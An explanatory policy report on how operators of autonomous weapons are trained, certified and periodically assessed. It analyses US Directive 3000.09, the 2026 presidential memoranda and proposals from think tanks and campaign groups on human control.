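# Training, certification and periodic performance review for operators of autonomous weapons

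## Who operates an autonomous weapon, and what could be assessed?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by its operator. Navies and air-defence forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to stop missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one at a time. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, described an emerging consensus among states that this autonomy needs limits and that people must keep responsibility for the use of force. The usual term for what people must keep is "human control", meaning the ability to understand, direct and stop a weapon's use of force. Official American texts use the term "human judgment" instead.

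Some of that control comes from engineering, such as a readable display or a stop button that works. The rest depends on people. Armed forces can train operators, certify that they meet a standard, recertify them later, and periodically review how they actually make decisions. What each of these measures could achieve depends on what the operator of an autonomous weapon does, which is often less obvious than the word "operator" suggests.

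### Three types of weapon

States have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Most discussion starts from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the directive's definition the most commonly cited. The directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

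A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks the seeker onto a particular tank, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself. Semi-autonomous weapons may also find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided the operator still selects the targets. A "specific target group" means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a model of aircraft, however narrowly described.

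By contrast, the Israeli Harpy is an autonomous weapon under that rule, because its crew chooses a class of target and an area to search but not a particular radar. The crew launches it towards the area, where it circles, searches for radar emissions and dives on a radar it finds.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement before, in the directive's words, "unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Phalanx gun on many warships is an example. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, and the crew can stop it firing.

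The same weapon can be classified as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. The Department of Defense recognises weapons that have both modes, and it counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous only because crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will find no target except the chosen one. The classification of those missiles therefore depends partly on the operator's conduct, and a crew that skips the procedures is in effect firing a different type of weapon.

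The definitions also do not settle how much a person must do. A participant in the 2023 revision, writing in War on the Rocks, calls it a myth that the directive prohibits autonomous weapons or that it requires a "human in the loop" (someone who must act before each use of force) at the tactical level. The text may also change soon. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. No new text seems to have been announced by early December. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

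### One engagement, from planning to report

Take a missile battery that guards an air base. The sequence below is simplified, and forces divide the work differently, but the decisions recur.

Planning starts hours or days before any shot. The commander, who authorises the weapon's use, decides which area the battery will defend, for how long, and against what kinds of target, for example cruise missiles and drones but not aircraft with people aboard. Boulanin and colleagues class limits on target type, time and area as controls on the weapon's parameters. They class measures such as keeping civilians out of the area as controls on the environment. For a battery, these could include rerouting airliners. The commander also decides how sure the crew must be before it fires. US and NATO air defenders have standard orders for this, ranging from "weapons hold", which allows fire only in self-defence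 or on a direct order, to "weapons free", which allows fire at anything the crew has not identified as friendly.

The operator then turns the order into settings. This work is clerical, but a mistyped boundary or a target category left switched on can have serious consequences even when the order is sound. The operator makes the first real decision when checking the settings on the screen against the order.

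Next the commander authorises automatic operation and the operator activates it. Boulanin and colleagues say the core problem of autonomous weapons arises at this step. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where. Legally, that person must still be reasonably certain of the effects. Activating the weapon therefore means judging every shot it might take before someone switches it off. An assessor could ask what the commander and operator knew about the airspace at the moment of activation.

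While the system runs, the operator monitors the objects on the display, the label the computer has given each one, and the state of the radar and launchers. The operator compares this information with flight plans, identification signals from friendly aircraft, and radio reports, and watches for traffic that no longer fits the plan.

When a fast-moving object appears, a battery in semi-autonomous mode does not fire until the operator selects the target, while a battery in operator-supervised mode fires unless the operator stops it. An operator who freezes therefore prevents the shot in the first mode and permits it in the second. The commander may require a higher headquarters to approve some engagements, typically those against crewed aircraft, and leave decisions about missiles to the battery. But when only seconds remain, whoever is at the console decides in practice whether to stop the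 weapon.

Afterwards the operator reports what the system engaged and what the crew saw and did. The commander decides whether to continue, change the settings or switch to another mode, and reports any engagement that went wrong. The Department of Defense calls an engagement unintended when it involves force against people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. Investigators therefore need a record of what the commander and operator did mean to attack. A bill described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. Those records would help explain why the system selected a target, but investigators would also need to know what was on the screen and when the operator responded to explain the operator's decision.

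### Commander and operator

Hepworth and colleagues draw on Australian military doctrine to separate command from control. A commander decides and leads, and has responsibility, authority and accountability. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. This military sense of the word differs from "human control" in the debate on autonomous weapons. They argue that as machines gain autonomy, the human role moves from control towards command, and that the popular phrase "meaningful human control" assumes a kind of micro-management. The argument fits the planning of the air-base engagement, where the commander sets most of the limits by choosing the area, time and target types, but it fits the last seconds badly, because someone still has to notice that a track is wrong and press a button.

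American doctrine seems to be moving operators towards monitoring. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an expected shift, set out in targeting principles from April 2026, from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements could be true if the crew's role in the loop is only to monitor.

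It is also unsettled who these operators will be. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and does not mention rank or trade. Today, an operator could be an air-defence specialist with years at a console or an infantry soldier with a new drone. The Pentagon is planning a separate Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo set December 4, 2026 as the date for directing the services on career fields and ratings (the Navy's enlisted trades) for robotics (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Any certification scheme would depend on first settling who the operators will be.

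### How supervision goes wrong

In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) explains why it is difficult for an operator to watch a system and intervene only occasionally. Most of the research she draws on concerns automation in other settings, not operators of autonomous weapons. She argues that users often cannot tell an automated system from an autonomous one, and that the problems may be very similar. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it still needs to be checked against weapon crews.

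Situation awareness means knowing what is going on well enough to act. The standard account has three levels: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A battery operator might see a new track, recognise that it is outside the airliners' corridor, and expect it to reach the base in two minutes. Loss of situation awareness can begin at any level, so an operator who sees every track may still not know which one matters.

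Complacency is a failure to keep checking a system that usually works. The operator's attention wanders or shifts to other tasks. Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect constant vigilance from people in supervisory roles, and one expert she interviewed described command centres where nothing happens for a long time and then something suddenly does. The more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when it fails.

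Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It overlaps with complacency but can affect even an attentive operator. If the display labels a track "missile", the operator may discount a radio call that says otherwise; if the display raises no alarm, the operator may conclude that there is no threat. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, while under-reliance means rejecting correct output, which at an air base can mean letting a real missile through. A good operator therefore decides case by case how far to trust the machine, based on what it can do. Investigators of the Patriot air-defence system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 had to deal with this problem.

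Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill through lack of practice. Automation speeds up this loss by doing tasks that operators would otherwise practice. An operator who has not identified an aircraft manually for a year may be slow to do so when the automatic label is wrong and speed matters.

### Reviewing the weapon and reviewing the person

Officials often answer questions about human control by pointing to reviews. The word "review" covers several quite different exercises, and a weapon can do well in one even if the people who use it do badly in another.

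| Review | What it asks | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of the weapon | Is the weapon, as planned or modified, consistent with the law? | Whether a particular crew will use it lawfully |
| Testing of the machine | Do hardware and software work in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts? | Whether operators will notice when they do not |
| Review of the training course | Does the course teach what the weapon can and cannot do? | Whether a given graduate learned it and still remembers |
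| Review of the operator's performance | How does this person decide when the system is right, and when it is wrong? | Whether bad decisions come from the person or from the equipment |

The Department of Defense's directive covers legal review, machine testing and periodic review of training in separate paragraphs. The department also has the military services certify that operators have been trained. The directive has no separate paragraph on periodically reviewing how each operator makes decisions.

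Tests of the machine are the easiest to mistake for an assessment of people, because people take part in them. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, US officials must verify that a demonstration has shown that its displays, procedures and training let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. The test crew represents all later crews. Its success is evidence about the design and, indirectly, the training course, but it is little evidence about an individual operator who takes over three years later.

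Reviews of training cover people as a group. Reviewers may find that the syllabus covers decoys and jamming, and that instructors teach it well, without learning whether anyone at the air base can currently recognise a decoy. Only a performance review examines how a particular operator makes decisions.

### Training, certification, recertification and performance review

Training builds the knowledge and habits that human control requires. The battery operator needs to know how the system labels tracks, what causes it to make errors, how to change modes, and what the commander's limits mean on the screen. Training can also give the operator practice with failures that are rare in service, but it cannot show that the operator has learned what it was meant to teach.

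Certification is a formal finding that a person or crew has met a standard and may operate a system. It excludes trainees who fall short of the standard, such as an operator who cannot stop an engagement in time. Its value depends on what the standard requires. A certificate based on attendance shows only that the operator sat through the course, whereas one based on a demanding simulated attack is evidence of what the operator could do on that day.

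Recertification repeats the certification finding after a set time or after a change in the system. Recertifying after a set time guards against skill decay. Recertifying after a change matters at least as much for weapons that run on software, because an update can alter which objects the computer labels hostile and make the operator's knowledge of the system out of date. Puscas expects that systems that keep learning in use will need additional training courses and methods.

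Periodic performance review assesses how an operator makes decisions, in tests or in recorded operations. Operators are most alert during announced tests, so one who passes them all may still accept whatever the display shows on an ordinary night shift, through complacency or automation bias. Assessors can look for this in recordings or use seeded trials, which are test cases with known answers placed among ordinary cases, usually without warning. The results could show a commander that one operator accepts wrong labels while another rejects correct ones. The two operators need opposite corrections, so the commander needs to know which errors each one makes as well as whether they passed.

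A serious objection to relying heavily on such results is that a poor score may reflect faults in the equipment rather than the operator. This could happen if people cannot keep up constant vigilance and displays overload them or conceal what the system is doing. Retraining or replacing the operator would then leave the fault in place for the next one. Performance review is still useful, but assessors should compare results within a crew. An operator who misses a false label that the others catch is probably the problem, but if most of the crew miss it, assessors should first look at the designers, the course and the commander who chose to run the battery in automatic mode with so little time to intervene.

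## What training do current rules require?

In the United States, the rules on training operators of autonomous weapons come mainly from two short paragraphs in the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. They require the military services to certify that operators have had the right training and to review that training periodically. The directive does not require the services to test operators again after certifying them.

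The Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness sets policy for training individuals, units and staffs. The services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies develop the training, doctrine and tactics for each weapon. Combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field such as space, must use each weapon in a way that fits its operators' training. If a battery's crew has trained only against missiles, a commander who uses the battery against crewed aircraft is arguably breaking the directive.

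The rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, but not to cyber weapons, mines or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters is a borderline case. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, staff who use that software would presumably need certified training too.

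### What a service certifies

Paragraph 2.9.b(7) requires a service to "certify that operators have been trained" in the weapon's capabilities, in doctrine, and in tactics, techniques and procedures (the standard ways of using the weapon). The training must prepare operators to exercise appropriate human judgment and to use the weapon with care, in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

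On a narrow reading of the directive's training requirement, a service complies once each operator has completed a course with the right content. On a stricter reading, operators count as trained to exercise judgment only if they can do it, and the service has to test whether they can. The narrow reading seems closer to the text, because the paragraph mentions no test or pass mark and sets no consequence for failure. On that reading, a certificate for attendance meets the requirement just as well as one earned in a simulated raid, and the directive sets no expiry date for either.

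The paragraph covers only operators. The commander who authorises automatic operation needs no certificate, even though that commander chooses the area, time and target types, which determine much of what the weapon will do.

The directive also requires the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to develop and maintain "workforce certification processes" and a curriculum, but these are for the people who test and verify weapons. No official has the same duty for operators, so each service devises its own arrangements. The Under Secretary also oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the weapon's autonomy, but the directive has no equivalent threshold for people, such as the share of false labels that an operator may accept and still pass.

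### What the periodic review covers

Paragraph 2.9.b(8) requires the services to "establish and periodically review" training, procedures and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The periodic review therefore covers the training, not the individual operator.

Testing some operators would be a sensible part of a training review, because a service cannot ensure understanding without checking whether people understand. The directive allows such testing but does not require it. Testing a sample is also only a way to judge the course. If a service with 200 operators tested 20 of them and found the course sound, it would still know nothing about the other 180 individually. The directive sets no interval for reviews either, so a review every year and a review every ten years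 could both pass as periodic.

The lack of an interval matters more for a weapon that runs on software than for one that never changes. Changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing must be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. The Department of Defense can also order extra tests for any new operating state. But the directive lets the service decide whether to brief or recertify a crew after an update.

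The directive contains some of what a service would need for reviewing individual performance. Its definition of a failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, sets standards for collecting data after fielding. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. The department could probably use these provisions to collect response times, overrides and missed errors from real operations. But it would collect them to keep the system safe, and a service that wanted to use them to judge individual operators would have to write its own rules.

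### Who checks the training before fielding

Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before fielding: the Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Besides the demonstration with a test crew, they must verify that adequate training, procedures and doctrine are available, periodically reviewed, and used by operators and commanders.

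The timing of this check limits what it can establish. A new weapon has few operators, and its training can hardly have been through a cycle of periodic review, so the officials are presumably looking at plans and at the experience of test units. They check again only if a later version differs substantially from the approved one, for instance in its algorithms, targets or operating environment. A complete turnover of crews would not trigger another check, nor would evidence that operators had forgotten their training.

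Officials must also confirm that the controls are readily understandable to trained operators. That finding depends on the training, so it might no longer hold if a service later shortened the course, even if the equipment stayed the same.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks and engage only materiel (equipment, not people). Operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels from materiel targets are also exempt. Autonomous weapons, such as jammers, are exempt if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

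The air-base battery would qualify for the exemption because it protects people on a fixed site, its operator can stop it, and its commander has limited it to missiles and drones. Phalanx would also qualify when defending a crewed ship against missiles. Operators of both weapons have very little time to act. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because armed forces have long experience with such defences and a crew that waits too long may die. But that case holds only if the weapon identifies its targets correctly. A battery that may fire only at missiles can still hit an airliner if its computer labels the airliner a missile, and the operator's training is then one of the few safeguards left.

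The exemption removes the three officials' check, so the organisation that provides the training also decides whether it is good enough. A service must still certify operators and review their training.

A waiver has a similar effect. In cases of urgent military need, the Vice Chairman or the Under Secretary for Policy, for Acquisition and Sustainment, or for Research and Engineering may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review, including its checks on training. The directive does not require a substitute check or set an end date for the waiver. The service must still certify its operators, because a different part of the directive requires it, but the training course for an urgently needed weapon is likely to be unfinished.

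A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether officials have ever sent a weapon back because the training for it was inadequate.

The American services have crew tests of their own. Leaving the details to the services is defensible, because the directive covers systems from homing missiles to ship defences, and a single pass mark or interval between tests would suit few of them. But these tests depend on the services' own rules and habits. A service could abolish its tests to save money and still comply with the directive, as long as it kept certifying that people had taken the course.

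### The overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for replacing the 2023 text. That deadline passed on September 3, apparently without a public replacement. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, but for now the 2023 text is the latest public version, so there are no new training clauses to compare with the old ones.

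The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what an update might contain. Its paragraph on the directive calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not mention certifying operators. Another part requires AI to be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The memorandum treats this as a property of the system. In a missile battery, though, the operator would often do the monitoring and correcting, so a badly trained crew may fail to control a weapon that meets the definition.

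The memorandum requires a yearly review, which is the most definite interval in any of these documents, but the review applies to the policy, not to operators. Officials could still use each review to add a recertification interval or a minimum standard for operators.

A separate order gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to develop and implement an AI curriculum for "relevant personnel" in national security. The curriculum is meant to teach them to use AI systems according to the applicable guidance and to keep up with what current AI can and cannot do. It might be useful to commanders, who need no certificate under the directive, but it would be less useful to battery operators, who need to know when their particular radar confuses a decoy with a missile.

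| Rule | Who needs training | In what | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator certification in the 2023 directive | Operators | Capabilities, doctrine and procedures, for using judgment and care | No interval | The service or agency |
| Training review in the 2023 directive | Operators and commanders | What the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions | Periodic review of the training, with no set interval | The service or agency, plus senior officials before some weapons enter use |
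| Tester certification in the 2023 directive | Staff who test and verify weapons | Testing and verification | No interval | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering maintains the process |
| AI curriculum in the 2026 memorandum | "Relevant personnel" in national security | Using AI according to guidance; its capabilities and limits | Personnel must keep their knowledge current, with no set interval | No checker named |

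### New doctrine and a new command

The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 would change what operators need to learn, because it foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine predicts that AI will raise the tempo of operations and says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war.

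These warnings are sound, but the report mentions no training requirement to go with them. An operator who has never seen the system fail will find it hard to follow an instruction not to rely on it too much. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

The directive requires services to train operators in the doctrine for their weapon, so doctrine does affect training. If the new targeting principles are added to the manuals for particular systems, operators who learned to initiate engagements will need to learn to supervise them, which would be a good reason to recertify them. The directive would require a service to review the course at some point, but not to recall operators who took the old version.

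The Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in September 2026 could eventually bring operators into one organisation. Ryan, in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the founding memo's promise of "dedicated military career pathways" for officers and enlisted personnel. These pathways would not necessarily include any test of how operators make decisions, but they would make regular testing easier to organise, because a force can more easily track operators who stay in one trade than soldiers who spend a few months with a drone and move on.

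The command's official mission, as Vincent reports it, is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems with industry. It does not mention certifying operators. The command is also unlikely to do much training soon, since the Pentagon wants it to reach initial capability by October 2027. Another body, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment for now, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, which does not describe any standard that the task force would apply to operators.

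Congress may want something different from the Pentagon's plan. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own career fields and the authority to run operational tests. No other version of the bill includes this provision, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the Pentagon's plan in the bill is uncertain.

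If either command is created, someone will have to decide who certifies its operators. The directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for certification. A command with powers like those of Special Operations Command could reasonably take on the same responsibility and set one standard for everyone who operates a given weapon. Without such a decision, an Army crew and a Marine crew with identical drones could be certified to quite different standards.

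On October 1, the Army's acting secretary ordered the service to expand its career fields for unmanned systems and robotics, according to the National Law Review. The order also speeds up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles and other equipment by fiscal year 2028. New specialists would have to finish their training at roughly the same time as the weapons arrive.

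### Training under pressure to move faster

Under the rules for counter-drone weapons, approval can get ahead of training. On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of these systems, some of which defend bases much as the air-base battery does. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises its terms. Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers are to issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, so operators can use a system while others finish the paperwork. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued counter-drone guidance in corrected form in November.

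Under the September memo, delivering a system counts as success only if people can use it lawfully and safely, which depends on training as well as on personnel, policies and permissions. But the summary of the memo gives no deadline, standard or inspector for the training, while an approval authority that takes more than 30 days to answer a request is reported to Hegseth's front office. Senior officials are therefore more likely to notice a late approval than inadequate training. The memo leaves the existing rules on operational use in place, so a commander could still refuse to switch on an approved system until the crew was ready.

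Recent evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its AI guidelines, although this evidence concerns development teams, not operators. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covered ten AI projects, some of them weapons or tools that identify targets. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which are nonbinding guidance.

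Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But records of operators' decisions would have to come from monitoring after deployment, and a project that collects nothing will leave assessors with only announced tests. The office that helps teach Pentagon staff about the guidelines was also understaffed. KJZZ reports that it had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the positions by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that better access to people who knew the guidelines would help in applying them.

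### Different standards among allies

Other countries describe the human role differently, which matters when forces fight together. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, identifies three policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, including the American phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. The article offers five draft procedures for units because the formal doctrine process has not yet released its own. If Australian and American crews defended the same base, each crew might hold a valid national certificate without either commander knowing what the other crew had practised. Before relying on an ally's certificate, a commander would want to see the test behind it or watch both crews handle the same simulated raid.

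A growing number of states and nongovernmental organisations are calling for international regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants lethal autonomous weapons banned. Campaigners generally prefer "meaningful human control" to the American wording, which they consider too weak. A ban would make operator training unnecessary for the weapons it covered. Under a treaty with stronger wording, someone would still have to decide what operators of any lawful weapons must be able to do, and how often to check.

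## Who has proposed regular assessment of operators, and why?

Explicit public proposals to test operators at regular intervals are rare. The best-known papers on human control of weapons call for adequate training, and several propose tests of the weapon, but none of the six compared below sets a timetable for testing individual operators. A less prominent paper or an internal military document may contain one. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, studied how American rules put human control into practice, and they warn that classified rules of engagement may contain more detail on operators' tasks.

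### Calls for training

Amoroso and Tamburrini come closest to proposing regular assessment in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics. They want a treaty with a section on training, which would require states to make users and decision-makers, including operators and commanders, aware of the limits of autonomous targeting. The training would cover what makes a weapon perform worse, such as unexpected encounters with an enemy's autonomous systems, and how to stay critical of a machine's advice.

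The proposal concerns knowledge of the machine and trust in it, and does not specify an examiner, a pass mark or an interval between tests. Its reasoning still leads towards testing. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept only a human veto when a weapon defends a crewed site or vehicle, as the air-base battery does. They argue that the quality of human involvement matters even more when people keep so few powers. A state that agreed would need a way to assess that quality.

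In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks in Geneva, the United States mainly described the duties in its own directive. It also noted that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if he or she only presses a button reflexively to approve the machine's recommendations. This could serve as an argument for performance review, because a few seeded trials might reveal such an operator when a record of attendance cannot. The United States did not draw that conclusion. It recommended better training and closer adherence to procedures, and it opposed new international standards because technology might soon make them obsolete.

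Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His principles require anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to know enough about it, the target and the surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful, and training is meant to support that judgment. Work considers individual performance only after something has gone wrong. He wants any unintended engagement against noncombatants investigated, and he lists operator error and poor training among the possible causes. An operator who accepted wrong labels for a year without harming a civilian could easily escape attention.

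### Tests of the weapon

Other proposals call for assessing the weapon rather than its operators. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, proposes building on the legal reviews that states must already conduct for new weapons. Reviewers would ask whether a commander can understand where and when the weapon might strike, and whether it reports enough for someone to decide if it should continue. They would repeat the review after changes to software or configuration. Article 36 considers national reviews insufficient on their own and wants a new legal duty to keep human control. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* also proposes a test for the system, based on time, geography and discernment.

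Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a former Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. Senior people would certify targets in advance, and manufacturers and armed services would have to prove that an offensive weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. The author expects little from real-time control because people make mistakes when they are under pressure and flooded with information, so the proposal relies less on operators.

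Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish between direct and indirect control, a distinction that may explain why so many proposals concentrate on the weapon. Direct control is about how far a system depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control is about how far people can trust the system's performance. Engineers can test a weapon's performance and apply the result, with some caution, to every copy of it, but one operator's test results can't be applied to other operators.

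In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey, who chairs the committee for which Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote, says a commander or operator should understand the target area at the start of a specific attack, notice and react to changes, be mentally engaged, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. An assessor could turn most of these requirements into test criteria, but Sharkey uses them to separate acceptable forms of control from unacceptable ones. He rejects any arrangement in which a program picks the target and a person only approves or vetoes it. That rules out the battery's automatic mode, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow. If Sharkey is right, certifying operators of such a battery would do little good, because the short time to veto would leave even a certified operator no time to question the target.

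| Proposal | What someone would assess | Who | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No test of people; users and decision-makers must learn the weapon's limits | States provide the training | No interval | None for individuals; weapons that people cannot understand are unacceptable |
| United States | Whether operators have had the right training | Officials who train and equip forces | No interval for operators; periodic review of training | Senior officials check the training before some weapons enter use |
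| CNAS | Why an engagement went wrong, including operator error and poor training | No investigator named | After unintended harm to noncombatants | Commanders take "appropriate action" |
| Article 36 | Whether the weapon allows enough human control | National weapon reviewers | During development and after significant changes | A new law would prohibit weapons that fail |
| Technology and Society | Whether the target is legitimate and the weapon outperforms people | Commanders, manufacturers and armed services | Before use | Offensive weapons that fall short stay out of use |
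| Sharkey | Whether a form of control leaves a person awareness, time and a way to stop | No assessor named | For each attack | Some forms of control are unacceptable |

These proposals barely cover fitness for duty, including fatigue, or whether operators still regard the weapon's shots as their own decisions, though an assessor might want to know both. Boulanin and colleagues describe a "moral buffer", in which users who feel distant from the consequences transfer responsibility to the machine. An operator could know the manual by heart and react quickly but no longer feel answerable for what the weapon does, and a written exam would not detect this.

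### The argument for checking again

None of these authors makes a full case for regular assessment, but their claims supply many of the steps in the argument. Human control is an ability that people have, and it varies and fades without practice. A certificate from two years ago does not show that an operator can control the weapon now, so operators need to be reassessed.

Control depends partly on people's capacities and partly on the weapon's engineering. The argument still holds if human capacity is necessary for control, and for the battery it clearly is, since its operator can stop it until shortly before it fires. A weapon that nobody can recall calls for a different kind of assessment. Work gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. Testing anyone's reactions at a console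 would be pointless for such a weapon, but it would still be useful to test the judgment of the person who decides to release it. Regular assessment should therefore cover the people who make the decisions that matter, who will often be commanders.

There is some evidence that an operator's capacity varies. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, report that fatigue, distress and mental overload slow drone pilots' reactions and lead to mistakes. Drone pilots fly aircraft by remote control, so their job is similar to the battery operator's but not the same. Hepworth and colleagues add that injury, isolation and psychological stress change how people behave in war. But much of this variation happens over hours or days, so an annual test cannot catch it. An exhausted operator needs a check at the start of the shift or a shorter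 shift.

Fading is slower and would be a better reason for periodic tests, but none of these authors measures how fast operators of autonomous weapons lose their skills. The claim rests on what people know about skill decay in general, and how often to test depends on the rate. An annual test would leave a crew unfit for most of the year if it lost the ability to spot false labels after six weeks, and would mostly waste time if the ability lasted three years. Some operators presumably also get better with experience, at least at the parts of the job they do every night.

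Changes to the weapon are a stronger reason to reassess operators than forgetting, because they matter even when operators remember all their training. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that the certification of a weapon that keeps learning may become less certain once the weapon meets conditions it was not tested in. An enemy can deliberately create such conditions with camouflage or electronic warfare. The operator's certification has the same weakness. Most AI systems do not learn after deployment, but software updates change them too.

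Even when an operator's certificate is old, a commander who works beside the operator every night probably knows more than any examiner about the operator's diligence and temperament. The commander is less likely to know how the operator handles the rare decisions that matter most. Suppose the battery's operator handles 20 tracks a night and the computer mislabels one track in 2,000. The commander would wait about 100 nights, on average, to see how the operator deals with a single wrong label, and might not notice it even then. A simulator could present ten wrong labels in an afternoon.

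A formal test may not always be the best response, even if it is reasonable to conclude that someone must check again. A service could spend the same hours on practice, or restrict automatic mode to crews who have used it recently. Testing also takes operators away from the console, so it is worthwhile only if the test resembles the real task and the result changes something, such as who may operate the console next week. The case for a new check after a major update or a long absence is therefore stronger than the case for any fixed interval.

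### Legitimacy

Campaigners for a ban have reason to be wary of a respectable system of operator examinations and certificates, because it could weaken the stigma against autonomous weapons by making them look like ordinary, well-managed equipment. In *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Human Rights Watch relies partly on that stigma, which it expects to influence even states and armed groups outside the treaty.

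It could also give governments an alternative to a treaty. This worry has some basis, because the American working paper of 2018 combined an account of training and certification with the argument that new international standards were impractical. In October 2026, the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for negotiations on additional rules, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those against.

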